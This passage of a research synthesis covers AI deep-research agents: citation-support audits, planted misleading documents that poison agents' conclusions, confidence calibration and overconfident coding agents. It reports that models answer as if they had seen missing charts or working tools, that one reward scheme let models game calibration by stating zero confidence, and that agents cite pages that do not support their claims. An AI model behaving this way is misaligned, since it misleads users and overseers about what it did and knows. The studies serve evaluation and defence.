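Other faults arise when a system adds citations after the text is finished, as Anthropic's research system does. A sentence may rest on the model's memory or on several pages at once, but the agent still has to find a page that fits. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar task in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. They gave four open models an answer about a research paper and asked which passage supported it. The models' first choice matched the human label 51% to 76% of the time, compared with 69% for a simple keyword search. Keyword search fell to 31% when the answer shared few words with the right passage. It also can't tell a passage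 that supports a claim from one that contradicts it, because both use similar words.

Agents make more mistakes when they blend several sources in one sentence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source deep research systems, in which some agents search, others write notes and a lead agent assembles the report. An AI judge compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of their sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences, and the agent that wrote research notes did so in 71%. Of the note-writing agent's mistakes, 79% were hallucinations and the rest were citation faults. An agent would make a citation fault if, for example, it wrote "both trials found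 fewer relapses" but linked to only one trial. Part of the difference may come from the models, since AI-Q uses a weaker model for note-writing than for the final report.

The lead agent introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Most involved citations, but about 31% of all errors were hallucinations. The third system, which used a small model at every stage, did much worse, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. It often made up a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that didn't contain it.

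Agents can also cite a secondhand report of a study instead of the study itself. A health website that repeats the trial's two relapse rates supports the agent's sentence, so the citation would pass a check for support. But the doctor would be relying on the website's interpretation of the trial, which might leave out what kind of patients took part. The audits described here didn't measure how often this happens.

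### What the audits found

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models research questions and a search tool. Software split each report into sentences, matched the sentences with their citations and fetched the pages. An AI judge then decided whether each page was on the subject and whether it supported the sentence. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on the subject, but only 39% to 77% supported the sentence. Six of the 11 show the pattern:

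| Model | Link opens | Page is on the subject | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The paper calls the last column factual accuracy, but it treats a cited page that doesn't mention a fact the same as one that contradicts it. The column therefore measures whether the cited pages support the claims, not whether the claims are true. Newer models didn't reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5.

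More searching seemed to make citations less reliable. When Onweller's team raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of sentences supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. The average fall was 42 percentage points (the paper writes "42%"). Nearly all the links still opened and led to relevant pages.

The paper attributes the fall to agents losing track of details as the number of sources grows, which fits what Hirsch and colleagues found about blended notes. The size of the fall is less certain. The starting values, 78.6% and 80.0%, may rest on very few citations, since 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5 would give those figures. The software also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage, so a long report that cites once per paragraph could score badly for that reason alone.

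Rao and colleagues looked only at whether links worked. They checked about 23,000 links from ten models and agents released in 2024 and 2025, and counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine had no copy. By this rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented 3.0% of its links and Google's deep research agent invented 13.3%. Google's agent averaged 113 links per report, about 15 of them invented. OpenAI's deep research agent invented 3.5%, or one or two per report, and another 6.6% of its links led to pages that had since disappeared.

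No archive holds every page, so this rule can misclassify a real page as invented. Amani and colleagues use the same method and call such links likely inventions. In a second test, Rao's team collected 168,021 links from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions written by experts. About 8% didn't open. Across the three models, the rate ranged from 5% in business to 11% in theology, but for Claude's links on health and medicine it reached 17%.

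Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, audited public products as they stood on 27 August 2025. They asked 303 questions, listed every statement and every source in each answer, and had a model judge which sources supported which statements. Citation accuracy is then:

citation accuracy = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

An answer scores 57% if four of its seven citations support what it says. GPT-5's deep research agent scored 79%, You.com's 72%, Copilot's 62% and Perplexity's 58%. Google's scored 50% in the results table but 40% in the text. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31%.

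The same study asked 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. The five deep research agents argued only one side in 55% to 95% of their answers. Another You.com agent always argued both. A one-sided answer can have perfect citations, because each citation only has to support its own sentence.

In biomedicine, Jeong checked 4,863 citations from three open-weight models. Only 0.7% of the identifiers didn't exist. Of the real papers, 15.9% didn't support the claims they were cited for according to one AI judge, and 10.6% according to another. About 74% of the papers cited in the test's model-written reference answers also didn't support the claims, so Jeong didn't use those answers as a standard.

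### Why the figures differ

| Audit | Systems tested | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025 | Links that apparently never existed | 3–13% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Deep research products, August 2025 | Citations that support their statement | About 40–80% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Commercial models up to spring 2026 | Cited sentences that the page supports | 39–77% |
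| Jeong | Three open-weight models, 2026 | Real papers that don't support the claim | 11–16% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source systems, 2026 | Sentences needing a citation that have adequate support | 7–59% |

Much of the disagreement concerns partial support. Jeong's main judge had a middle category, and it rated 37% of the papers as fully supporting the claim, 47% as partly supporting it and 16% as not supporting it. If partial support counted as failure, 63% would fail, about as many as for the worst commercial model in Onweller's audit. (Jeong's text puts the middle category at 28%, which would make the total 44%.)

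The audits also differ in how they treat sentences with no citation. Suppose a report makes ten claims that need a source, and gives correct citations for five and none for the rest. It would score 100% on *DeepTRACE*'s citation accuracy measure but 50% on Hirsch and colleagues' measure, which counts a missing citation as a failure.

The measured rate of unsupported citations also depends on the checker. Goo and colleagues ran five automatic checkers on the same answers and got rates from about 3% to about 18%. Most of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. For example, if 5 of 100 citations are bad, a checker that catches all 5 but also rejects a tenth of the good ones will report about 15%. The checkers mostly agreed on which citations were sound, but when one checker flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time.

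A checker can also wrongly fail a citation because it hasn't seen the whole source. Goo and colleagues warn that giving it only the beginning of a passage can raise the apparent failure rate several times over. Onweller's relevance judge saw 5,000 characters of each page. The paper mentions this limit only for relevance, but if it also applied when checking support, some of the failures are false. Jeong made a different mistake at first, counting papers as invented when the database was too busy to respond, which inflated the rate of invented papers more than tenfold.

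None of these audits covers GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. Those models may well cite more accurately, but newer versions don't always improve, since Opus 4.6 cited less accurately than Opus 4.5. With models from early 2026, a reader could expect nearly every link to open, but a large minority of the linked pages would not fully support the sentences that cite them.

### When the source itself is wrong

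A page can support the sentence that cites it and still be a poor source. A forum, for example, is a poor source on relapse rates, though it can be a good one on what patients complain about. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that pages written by users, such as forum posts, make up 12.1% of citations in commercial systems like Gemini Deep Research. In Rao's test, 18% of GPT-5.1's links led to the forum site Reddit, versus under 1% for the other models.

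In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an agent comes across a misleading document. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write credible-looking documents supporting it. They added these documents to the sources available to the agents, without publishing anything online. The main tests used two open-source research systems, each with three models.

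Adding one misleading document raised the share of reports that reached the false conclusion from zero to 54.7%. Further documents made little difference, and the share peaked at 61% with three. The researchers planted the documents, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary search would turn up such a page. The zero rate without a misleading document is unsurprising, because many of the conclusions involved methods or events that don't exist, which an agent would be unlikely to invent by itself.

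Timing made the biggest difference. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports if they received the document before starting their research, 44.2% if they received it during the search, and 85.5% if they received it just before writing the report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that further research gives an agent the chance to find contrary evidence or to drop the document in favour of better ones.

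This seems to conflict with Zhan's finding that deep research agents rely most on documents from early in their search. But Zhan's team compared documents that the agents had found themselves, and an agent can overlook a late search result among many earlier ones. Zhu's team introduced the document when the agent was about to write, which probably made it much harder to miss.

Documents that looked like research papers misled the agents in 61% of reports, compared with 53% for blogs, 44% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. A document's position in the search results had almost no effect. Google's Gemini Deep Research also adopted false conclusions, in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. However, the researchers had to supply these documents as files, and an agent might reasonably trust a user's own files more than a page it found online.

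The agents often missed these errors while working on a report, even though the models could recognise the documents as false when asked to check them. Before the experiment, the researchers had five models with search tools check each document and kept only those that all five judged misleading. The five included all three models that later ran the open-source agents.

### How well specialists check claims

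Researchers usually test automatic checkers against human judgement, which has its own limits. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from deep research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among them, four unsupported for every supported one. They made the unsupported claims by adding errors to real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. The specialists knew that the task contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

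The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%, because that share was unsupported. Even if the specialists misjudged every supported claim, they must also have accepted at least about a quarter of the planted errors.

The specialists did much better when they could review an AI checker's verdict and its evidence. After three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, they got 90.9% right. In the first of these rounds, a correct checker led them to fix their own mistake on 22% of the hidden claims, and a wrong one misled them on 3%. They never corrected a mistake that the checker had also made, which suggests that they improved because of the checker's evidence and not because they were looking at the claims again.

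Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, but the result still casts doubt on any audit that relies on one person's quick verdict. *DeepTRACE* compared its AI judge with human labels on 100 claims and found only a moderate correlation (0.62), though some of the disagreements may have been the humans' mistakes. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in Huang's test set lacked support in the wider literature. The team had picked important and risky claims, so the share in whole reports is probably lower.

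### Fetching the source and checking the claim

Dead links are the easiest fault to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests each link and looks for it in the Wayback Machine, and let them replace the bad ones. The share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it, though most of those pages probably existed. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the program had already rejected. Fixing dead links also doesn't ensure that the cited pages support what the models wrote.

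Hirsch and colleagues tested two ways to improve how well cited sources support what AI-Q writes, on 50 research questions. One replaced the notes that reached the lead agent with extracts from the original pages. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Sentences needing a citation that have adequate support | Citations that support their sentence |
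|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

The quality of the reports stayed about the same. The gains of about 5 points in the middle column are slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty of each figure, so they could partly be chance. The larger gain in the last column makes sense because an agent that reads the original wording has fewer chances to attach a claim to the wrong page.

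A separate checker can examine the finished report. Huang's team built one that reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and asks detailed questions about each. It judged 83.4% of claims correctly, compared with 58.5% for the best older method, which relied on short excerpts from search results. This comparison may overstate the checker's advantage, because earlier versions of it had helped the specialists revise the labels used to score both methods. The checker cost $1.16 per claim, or $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost of such a report to about $21, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

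Citation checkers can't always read the full source. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) tested a tool that helps peer reviewers check the references in scientific papers. The tool found a free full text for only 57.6% of references, and in a trial on eight manuscripts, 71% of its verdicts were right. It found the relevant passage 98% of the time in abstracts but only 68% in complete papers. In the doctor's example, the relapse rates might appear in the abstract, while the requirement of two earlier episodes might appear only in the methods section.

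Another approach is to choose how many bad citations an imperfect checker may miss. Goo and colleagues set their checker's threshold so that it caught 90% of the unsupported citations in a human-labeled sample. It also caught 90% of similar ones. It caught only 37% in a harder set, where the cited passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. Real mistakes probably look more like the harder set. Adjusting the threshold on harder examples brings the rate back to 90%, but the checker then sends more good citations to a person for review.

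Misleading sources are harder to guard against. In one of the two open-source systems, Zhu and colleagues told the agent to treat information as unverified until it had found independent support. This lowered the rate of false conclusions from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report instead lowered it to 20–58%. Using both methods worked best for two models, with a rate as low as 15%, but the third model's rate was 62%, worse than with either method alone. The second agent searched the same collection of sources, so it could find the misleading document again and take it as confirmation.

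### Whether searching still beats answering from memory

The strongest reason to prefer an answer with sources is that readers can check it. If 60 of a report's 100 citations support their claims, a reader can open the pages to confirm those 60 claims and learn which 40 need better evidence. An answer from memory gives the reader no pages to open. Only readers who check get this benefit, and links raise other readers' trust whether or not the linked pages support the claims.

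Jeong's experiment with hard biomedical questions found no clear benefit from searching. GPT-5.5 met the standard on 67% of the questions with search tools and 61% without them, while GLM-5.1 managed 27% with tools and 31% without. These questions have no settled answer, and models earned marks for mentioning known mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. A model with enough background knowledge can do both without searching, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well agents look up a specific number. Searching should still make answers more accurate when the facts are recent or obscure.

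Zhu's experiment shows that searching can cause errors, since the agents reached the false conclusions only after encountering the misleading documents. Searching prevents some errors of memory but introduces others from bad sources, and it is unclear how the two compare across ordinary questions. Searching is probably worthwhile for the doctor's question because the answer depends on a specific trial. If a model's memory holds only the claim that the drug "reduces relapse", its answer can't include the two rates or describe which patients took part. If the agent names the trial but attaches the wrong link, the doctor can still find the article by its title.

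## Whether stated confidence shows when an agent is wrong

Stated confidence could reduce how many sources users have to check. If an agent gave high probabilities to its right answers and low ones to its wrong answers, a user would need to check only the low-probability answers.

### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose two agents answer the same ten questions, and both get the first seven right and the last three wrong. One varies its confidence, and the other states 70% every time.

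| Answers | Result | Varying agent: confidence | Varying agent: squared gap | Constant agent: confidence | Constant agent: squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 6 and 7 | Right | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 8 to 10 | Wrong | 80% | 0.64 | 70% | 0.49 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers:

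ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. The varying agent got all five of its 90% answers right, a gap of 10 points, but only two of its five 80% answers, a gap of 40 points. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25. The constant agent's answers all fall in one bin, where its confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so its ECE is 0, the best possible score.

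AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The varying agent gives the right answer higher confidence in 15 pairs and equal confidence in the other six, so its AUROC is (15 + 3)/21, or 0.86. The constant agent's confidence is tied in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

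The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which Princeton's predictability score subtracts from 1:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − result)²

Lower is better. The varying agent scores 0.205 and the constant agent 0.21, so the two look almost equal although their strengths are opposite.

A user with time to check five answers would find all three errors by checking the ones the varying agent gave with 80% confidence. With the constant agent, the user could only pick five at random and would probably find one or two of the errors.

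### Before, during and after a coding task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. For each task, an agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. Some estimates were made before work began, using only the task description and existing code. Others were made a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or after a review of the finished patch (the proposed code change). The estimating agents could read files but not run tests. Some averages in the table are calculated from the reported overconfidence.

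| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted from the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC from the finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. Underconfidence was much rarer, with only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks below 30%.

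AUROC was slightly lower for all three models when the reviewer had seen the patch than when it had seen only the task, even though seeing the patch should make a reviewer a better judge. These differences could be chance (Claude's 0.55, for example, has a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.67), so the safer conclusion is that seeing the patch didn't help.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewing agent, which then focuses on how the patch looks and thinks less about what makes the task hard. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, it estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk as having to know a setting's exact name without an outside reference. After reading the patch, the reviewing agent said the logic "seems sound" and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

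The effect on calibration was less consistent. Seeing the patch raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.35 to 0.42 for GPT and barely changed it for Claude. It lowered Gemini's ECE from 0.77 to 0.66, because Gemini's earlier estimates had been close to 100% for almost every task.

Drops in confidence during a run were no more useful for spotting failure. All three models became less confident as they worked, but by about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in the successful runs (46 points against 38).

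A different model won't necessarily review patches more strictly. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

### Tools that report errors and tools that don't

An agent's tools can affect its confidence too. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after further training with the tool. They averaged its stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

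| Test and tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024, competition maths (code) | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500, maths problems (code) | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search raised the model's stated confidence in its wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback. Faulty code often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and a page that shares words with the question can look like evidence for the answer. If the doctor's agent finds three pages about the drug, no error message will warn it that none of them covers relapse.

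Search still raised the share of right answers on Natural Questions from 16% to 43%. It probably also narrowed the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, even though the model was more confident in its remaining wrong answers. Without tools, the model's average confidence was about 72 points above its accuracy, assuming it was as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones. After training with search, its calibration error was 53 points.

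The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the task, because the model used search for factual questions and code for maths. Even with code, the model stated almost 90% confidence in its wrong answers. But the explanation fits the coding study, where reviewers that couldn't run tests were very sure of patches that failed.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Models don't adjust their confidence enough for difficulty. Michael and colleagues showed this by asking eleven models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models also had to state the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The researchers could calculate the correct probability from US life tables.

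When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34%, but the true chance of being right was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 81%, and the true chance was 92%. They were also underconfident on two easier tests, one of science questions and one of reading comprehension, and overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam.

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. The varying agent in the ten-answer example shows it, because its confidence fell only from 90% to 80% while its accuracy fell from 100% to 40%.

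This effect makes it harder to decide which answers to check. Most errors occur on hard questions, where the agent overstates its confidence the most, and users may waste time checking answers to easy questions because the agent understated its confidence.

### The tone of an answer and a stated probability

Most users never ask an agent for a probability, so they can judge its confidence only from the wording. "The drug cuts relapse by a third" reads the same whether the agent would put its chance of being right at 95% or at 55%.

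Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) looked at how chatbots' answers change over time. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases they clearly answered inconsistently, and one model failed to give a coherent answer at all.

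A handful of cases is too few to show how often answers change, and a chatbot's short answer involves less work than an agent's report. But someone who asks once sees only that day's answer. If the wording is equally confident every day, they can't use it to tell whether that answer is wrong, just as they can't with the agent that always states 70%.

A stated probability is easier to test than a confident tone, but it is an imprecise measure of the model's knowledge. In the lifespan test, 91% of the chat models' probabilities were multiples of five, as people's often are, compared with 61% for reasoning models. Michael and colleagues also suggest that training on human ratings may inflate stated confidence if people prefer assured answers, so a stated probability, like a confident tone, could overstate how likely an answer is to be right.

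A single confidence number also doesn't show why an agent is unsure. The agent might be sure of the relapse rates but unsure whether the doctor's patient has had one earlier episode or several. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asked agents for two numbers, one for confidence in the next action and one for how much the request left unclear. In a test where half of the household tasks lacked necessary details, this made agents better at deciding when to ask the user a question. Their F1 score was 73% higher than with the simplest method, which asks for a single confidence number. F1 combines the share of unclear requests they asked about with the share of their questions that were necessary.

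### Whether newer models are better calibrated

Some results suggest that calibration is improving. In the lifespan test, five reasoning models averaged an ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for six chat models. The Princeton researchers also found that recent agents were better calibrated, but on GAIA these agents were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The three models in the coding study were newer than any in the lifespan test, yet their predictions based on the finished patch were 34 to 55 points too high.

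The models' age therefore can't explain the conflict, but task difficulty explains much of it. An agent that always states 90% confidence is overconfident by 11 points if it is right 79% of the time, the average for the eleven models, and by 55 points on coding tasks with a 35% success rate.

The tasks also call for different kinds of estimate. A reasoning model can use what it knows about how long people live to work out the odds that a guess about someone's lifespan is right, but a patch reviewer has to find a fault that nobody has pointed out. The wording of the request also affects the estimates. When the researchers told reviewers to look for bugs before estimating, average predictions fell by 12 to 15 points.

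None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which may well be better calibrated on tasks they usually complete. For choosing which answers to check, calibration matters less than discrimination, meaning whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the coding study, the AUROC, which measures discrimination, was only 0.51 to 0.64 for confidence estimates made before the work and after the patch, where 0.5 is chance.

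### How much the remedies help

Better instructions, later correction and training have all reduced calibration error but improved discrimination less. The results below come from the coding study, Xuan and colleagues, and Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026). The models and tasks differ, so the rows don't show which remedy is best. In the last row, ECE covers all steps and AUROC only the first three.

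| Remedy | Model and task | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the reviewer to look for bugs | Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.37 to 0.24 | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| Recalibration afterwards | GPT-5.2-Codex, coding | 0.42 to 0.01 | 0.58, unchanged |
| Training that rewards calibration | Qwen2.5-3B, new factual questions | 0.61 to 0.19 | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| Training on final outcomes | Qwen2.5-7B, household tasks in a text-based world | 0.42 to 0.05–0.12 | 0.69 to 0.74–0.79 |

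In one case, a one-line fix failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. A reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, having noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. For GPT, though, the instruction to look for bugs lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches. For Claude and Gemini, estimates fell more for bad patches, but that difference could be chance. The instruction also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

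Developers can lower inflated estimates without a longer review by using Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past estimates and actual results, then uses it to adjust new estimates. This nearly eliminated GPT's calibration error. But the adjusted estimates stay in the same order, so they are no better than the originals for deciding which patches to check first. The curve also depends on the tasks used to fit it. If an agent succeeds on 35% of those tasks, the adjusted estimates will probably be too low for work where it succeeds 70% of the time.

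Training can change a model's confidence estimates. Damani and colleagues gave a model one point for a right answer, then subtracted the squared gap between its stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Under this rule, a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average deduction is 0.21 points for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating 90%.

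Xuan and colleagues found a loophole when they applied this reward to search agents. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets no penalty and the same reward as a right answer given with 0% confidence. A model can therefore avoid penalties by giving poor answers and stating no confidence in them. One model trained this way reached an ECE of 0.09 on Natural Questions, but its accuracy was only 22%, compared with 43% after ordinary training.

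Their alternative keeps right and wrong answers apart. For a stated confidence q, the rewards are:

right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

The two β values set how strongly confidence counts. A right answer earns at least 1, and a wrong answer earns at most 0. If the two values are equal, stating the true chance of being right still earns the most on average. With this reward, the same model kept its accuracy.

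The improvement held on a different set of questions, as the table shows, and when the models searched the live web instead of a stored copy of Wikipedia. The researchers trained a separate model for maths with code. Its ECE on the 2024 competition problems fell from 0.69 to 0.57, which is still very poor. All the models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the method would help the far larger models behind commercial agents.

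These rewards score a single answer, whereas Hathidara trained an agent to predict how a whole task would end. The agent made six attempts at each task and stated at every step how likely the attempt was to succeed. Training then compared each estimate with the attempt's result.

The large fall in ECE does not necessarily mean that the agent got better at telling which attempts would succeed. Most attempts failed, so only about 6% of its steps belonged to successful ones, and an agent that stated 6% confidence at every step would have an ECE near zero. Under four versions of the reward, the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, so a large part of what it learned was that it usually fails.

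The early steps where the agent was most confident provide better evidence. Among the top 10% by confidence, the share that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Overall, about 20% of attempts succeeded.

The agent learned which tasks it was likely to fail, but when Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, training hadn't clearly improved its ability to tell which ones failed. An agent like this could pass difficult requests to a person early on, but it couldn't reliably choose the best of several reports on the same question.

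Training in a second text-based world helped the agent tell attempts apart during the first three steps, but the benefit disappeared over the full run. A model twice the size also improved slightly in the original world. Each result came from a new round of training, so together they suggest that the method can carry over to another world or a larger model, but not that an agent, once trained, can judge itself on unfamiliar tasks.

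Comparing repeated runs requires no training. A user could ask the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning, which might expose the kind of inconsistency that Full Fact found. The main drawback is the number of model calls, since taking five samples at every step of a 40-step task requires 200. Matsnev rejected repeated sampling for this reason and tested only the confidence that agents stated on request, so the study doesn't measure how much repetition would help.

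Agreement between models or between runs can also be misleading. Before starting work, the three models in the coding study made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Repeated runs of one agent can share a mistake too, for example if they all rely on the same incomplete notes.

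## What an answer leaves out

A reader can check only what a report contains. The doctor who asked about relapse can open each link and compare the page with the sentence that cites it. But the links won't show her a trial that the agent failed to download or a condition that it dropped from its notes. She is also unlikely to learn of these omissions from the agent's stated confidence.

Context can go missing in several ways. A file may never reach the model, or the agent may choose one reading of an unclear request without saying so. A summary may leave out the conditions attached to a finding. The agent may also run into an obstacle and not mention it.

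### Files that never arrived

A user who attaches a contract and asks for a summary assumes the model has received it. Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay written by Claude, lists ways this assumption can be wrong. The upload may not finish, a PDF may contain only scanned images with no extractable text, or a link may lead to a login page. If the harness passes on no text and no error message, the model receives only the request and perhaps a file name. It can still write a typical contract summary because it has learned what such summaries look like. The essay doesn't measure how often uploads fail.

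To measure how models respond when an input is missing, OpenAI took questions about charts from scientific papers, removed the charts and counted how often a model answered as if it could see them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the older model o3 did this 87% of the time and GPT-5 did it 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks made partly or wholly impossible, for example by deleting part of the request or disabling a tool, and had rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish.

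Later models did much worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, gives 34% for GPT-5.1 and 54% for GPT-5.2. Two related tests used browsing tools that returned errors and coding tasks that were impossible or nearly so.

| Share of misleading answers | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart removed | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% |
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
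| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from August 2025 and the others from December. OpenAI may have changed the tests in between, so the rise from 9% to 34% is less certain than the one from 34% to 54%. OpenAI calls all of these "deception", meaning that an answer misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. An answer about an unseen chart fits that definition even if the model just produced a likely number.

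The format of the answer matters too. When the prompt set strict rules, such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2 answered 89% of the time even though the chart was missing. OpenAI attributes this to the model putting the format ahead of reporting the missing chart. That can't be the whole explanation, because the format made no difference to GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 even under looser rules. Software that calls a model often requires a bare number or a fixed set of fields. Unless one of the permitted values means "input missing", a model that follows the format has to make something up.

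GPT-5.2's result is now a year old. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports a similar test in which the task needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit that it couldn't search ten times as often as Astra. That is a large improvement, but the ratio alone doesn't show how often either model failed, since the rates could be 50% and 5% or 10% and 1%.

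Everyday rates are much lower because the model usually receives the user's inputs. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic before its release, GPT-5.2 gave misleading answers of any kind 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The newer model therefore misled users less often overall, but it did worse when a chart was missing. For a user whose upload has just failed, the risk is closer to the missing-chart rate.

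A partly missing file can be harder to notice than a wholly missing one. Suppose the software cuts off a 60-page contract after page 40. The agent's summary can quote those 40 pages accurately, so every quotation will pass a check. But if the termination clause is on page 52, the agent may wrongly report that the contract has none. Claims that something doesn't exist depend on a complete reading. Similarly, "we found no trials in older patients" could mean that no such trials exist, that the search used the wrong words or that the search tool failed.

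### Requests with more than one meaning

The doctor asked about adults who had recovered from depression but didn't say how many earlier episodes her patient had had. An agent could ask her, choose an interpretation and state it, or choose one without telling her. In that last case, the report may answer a different question from hers, even if its title repeats her words exactly.

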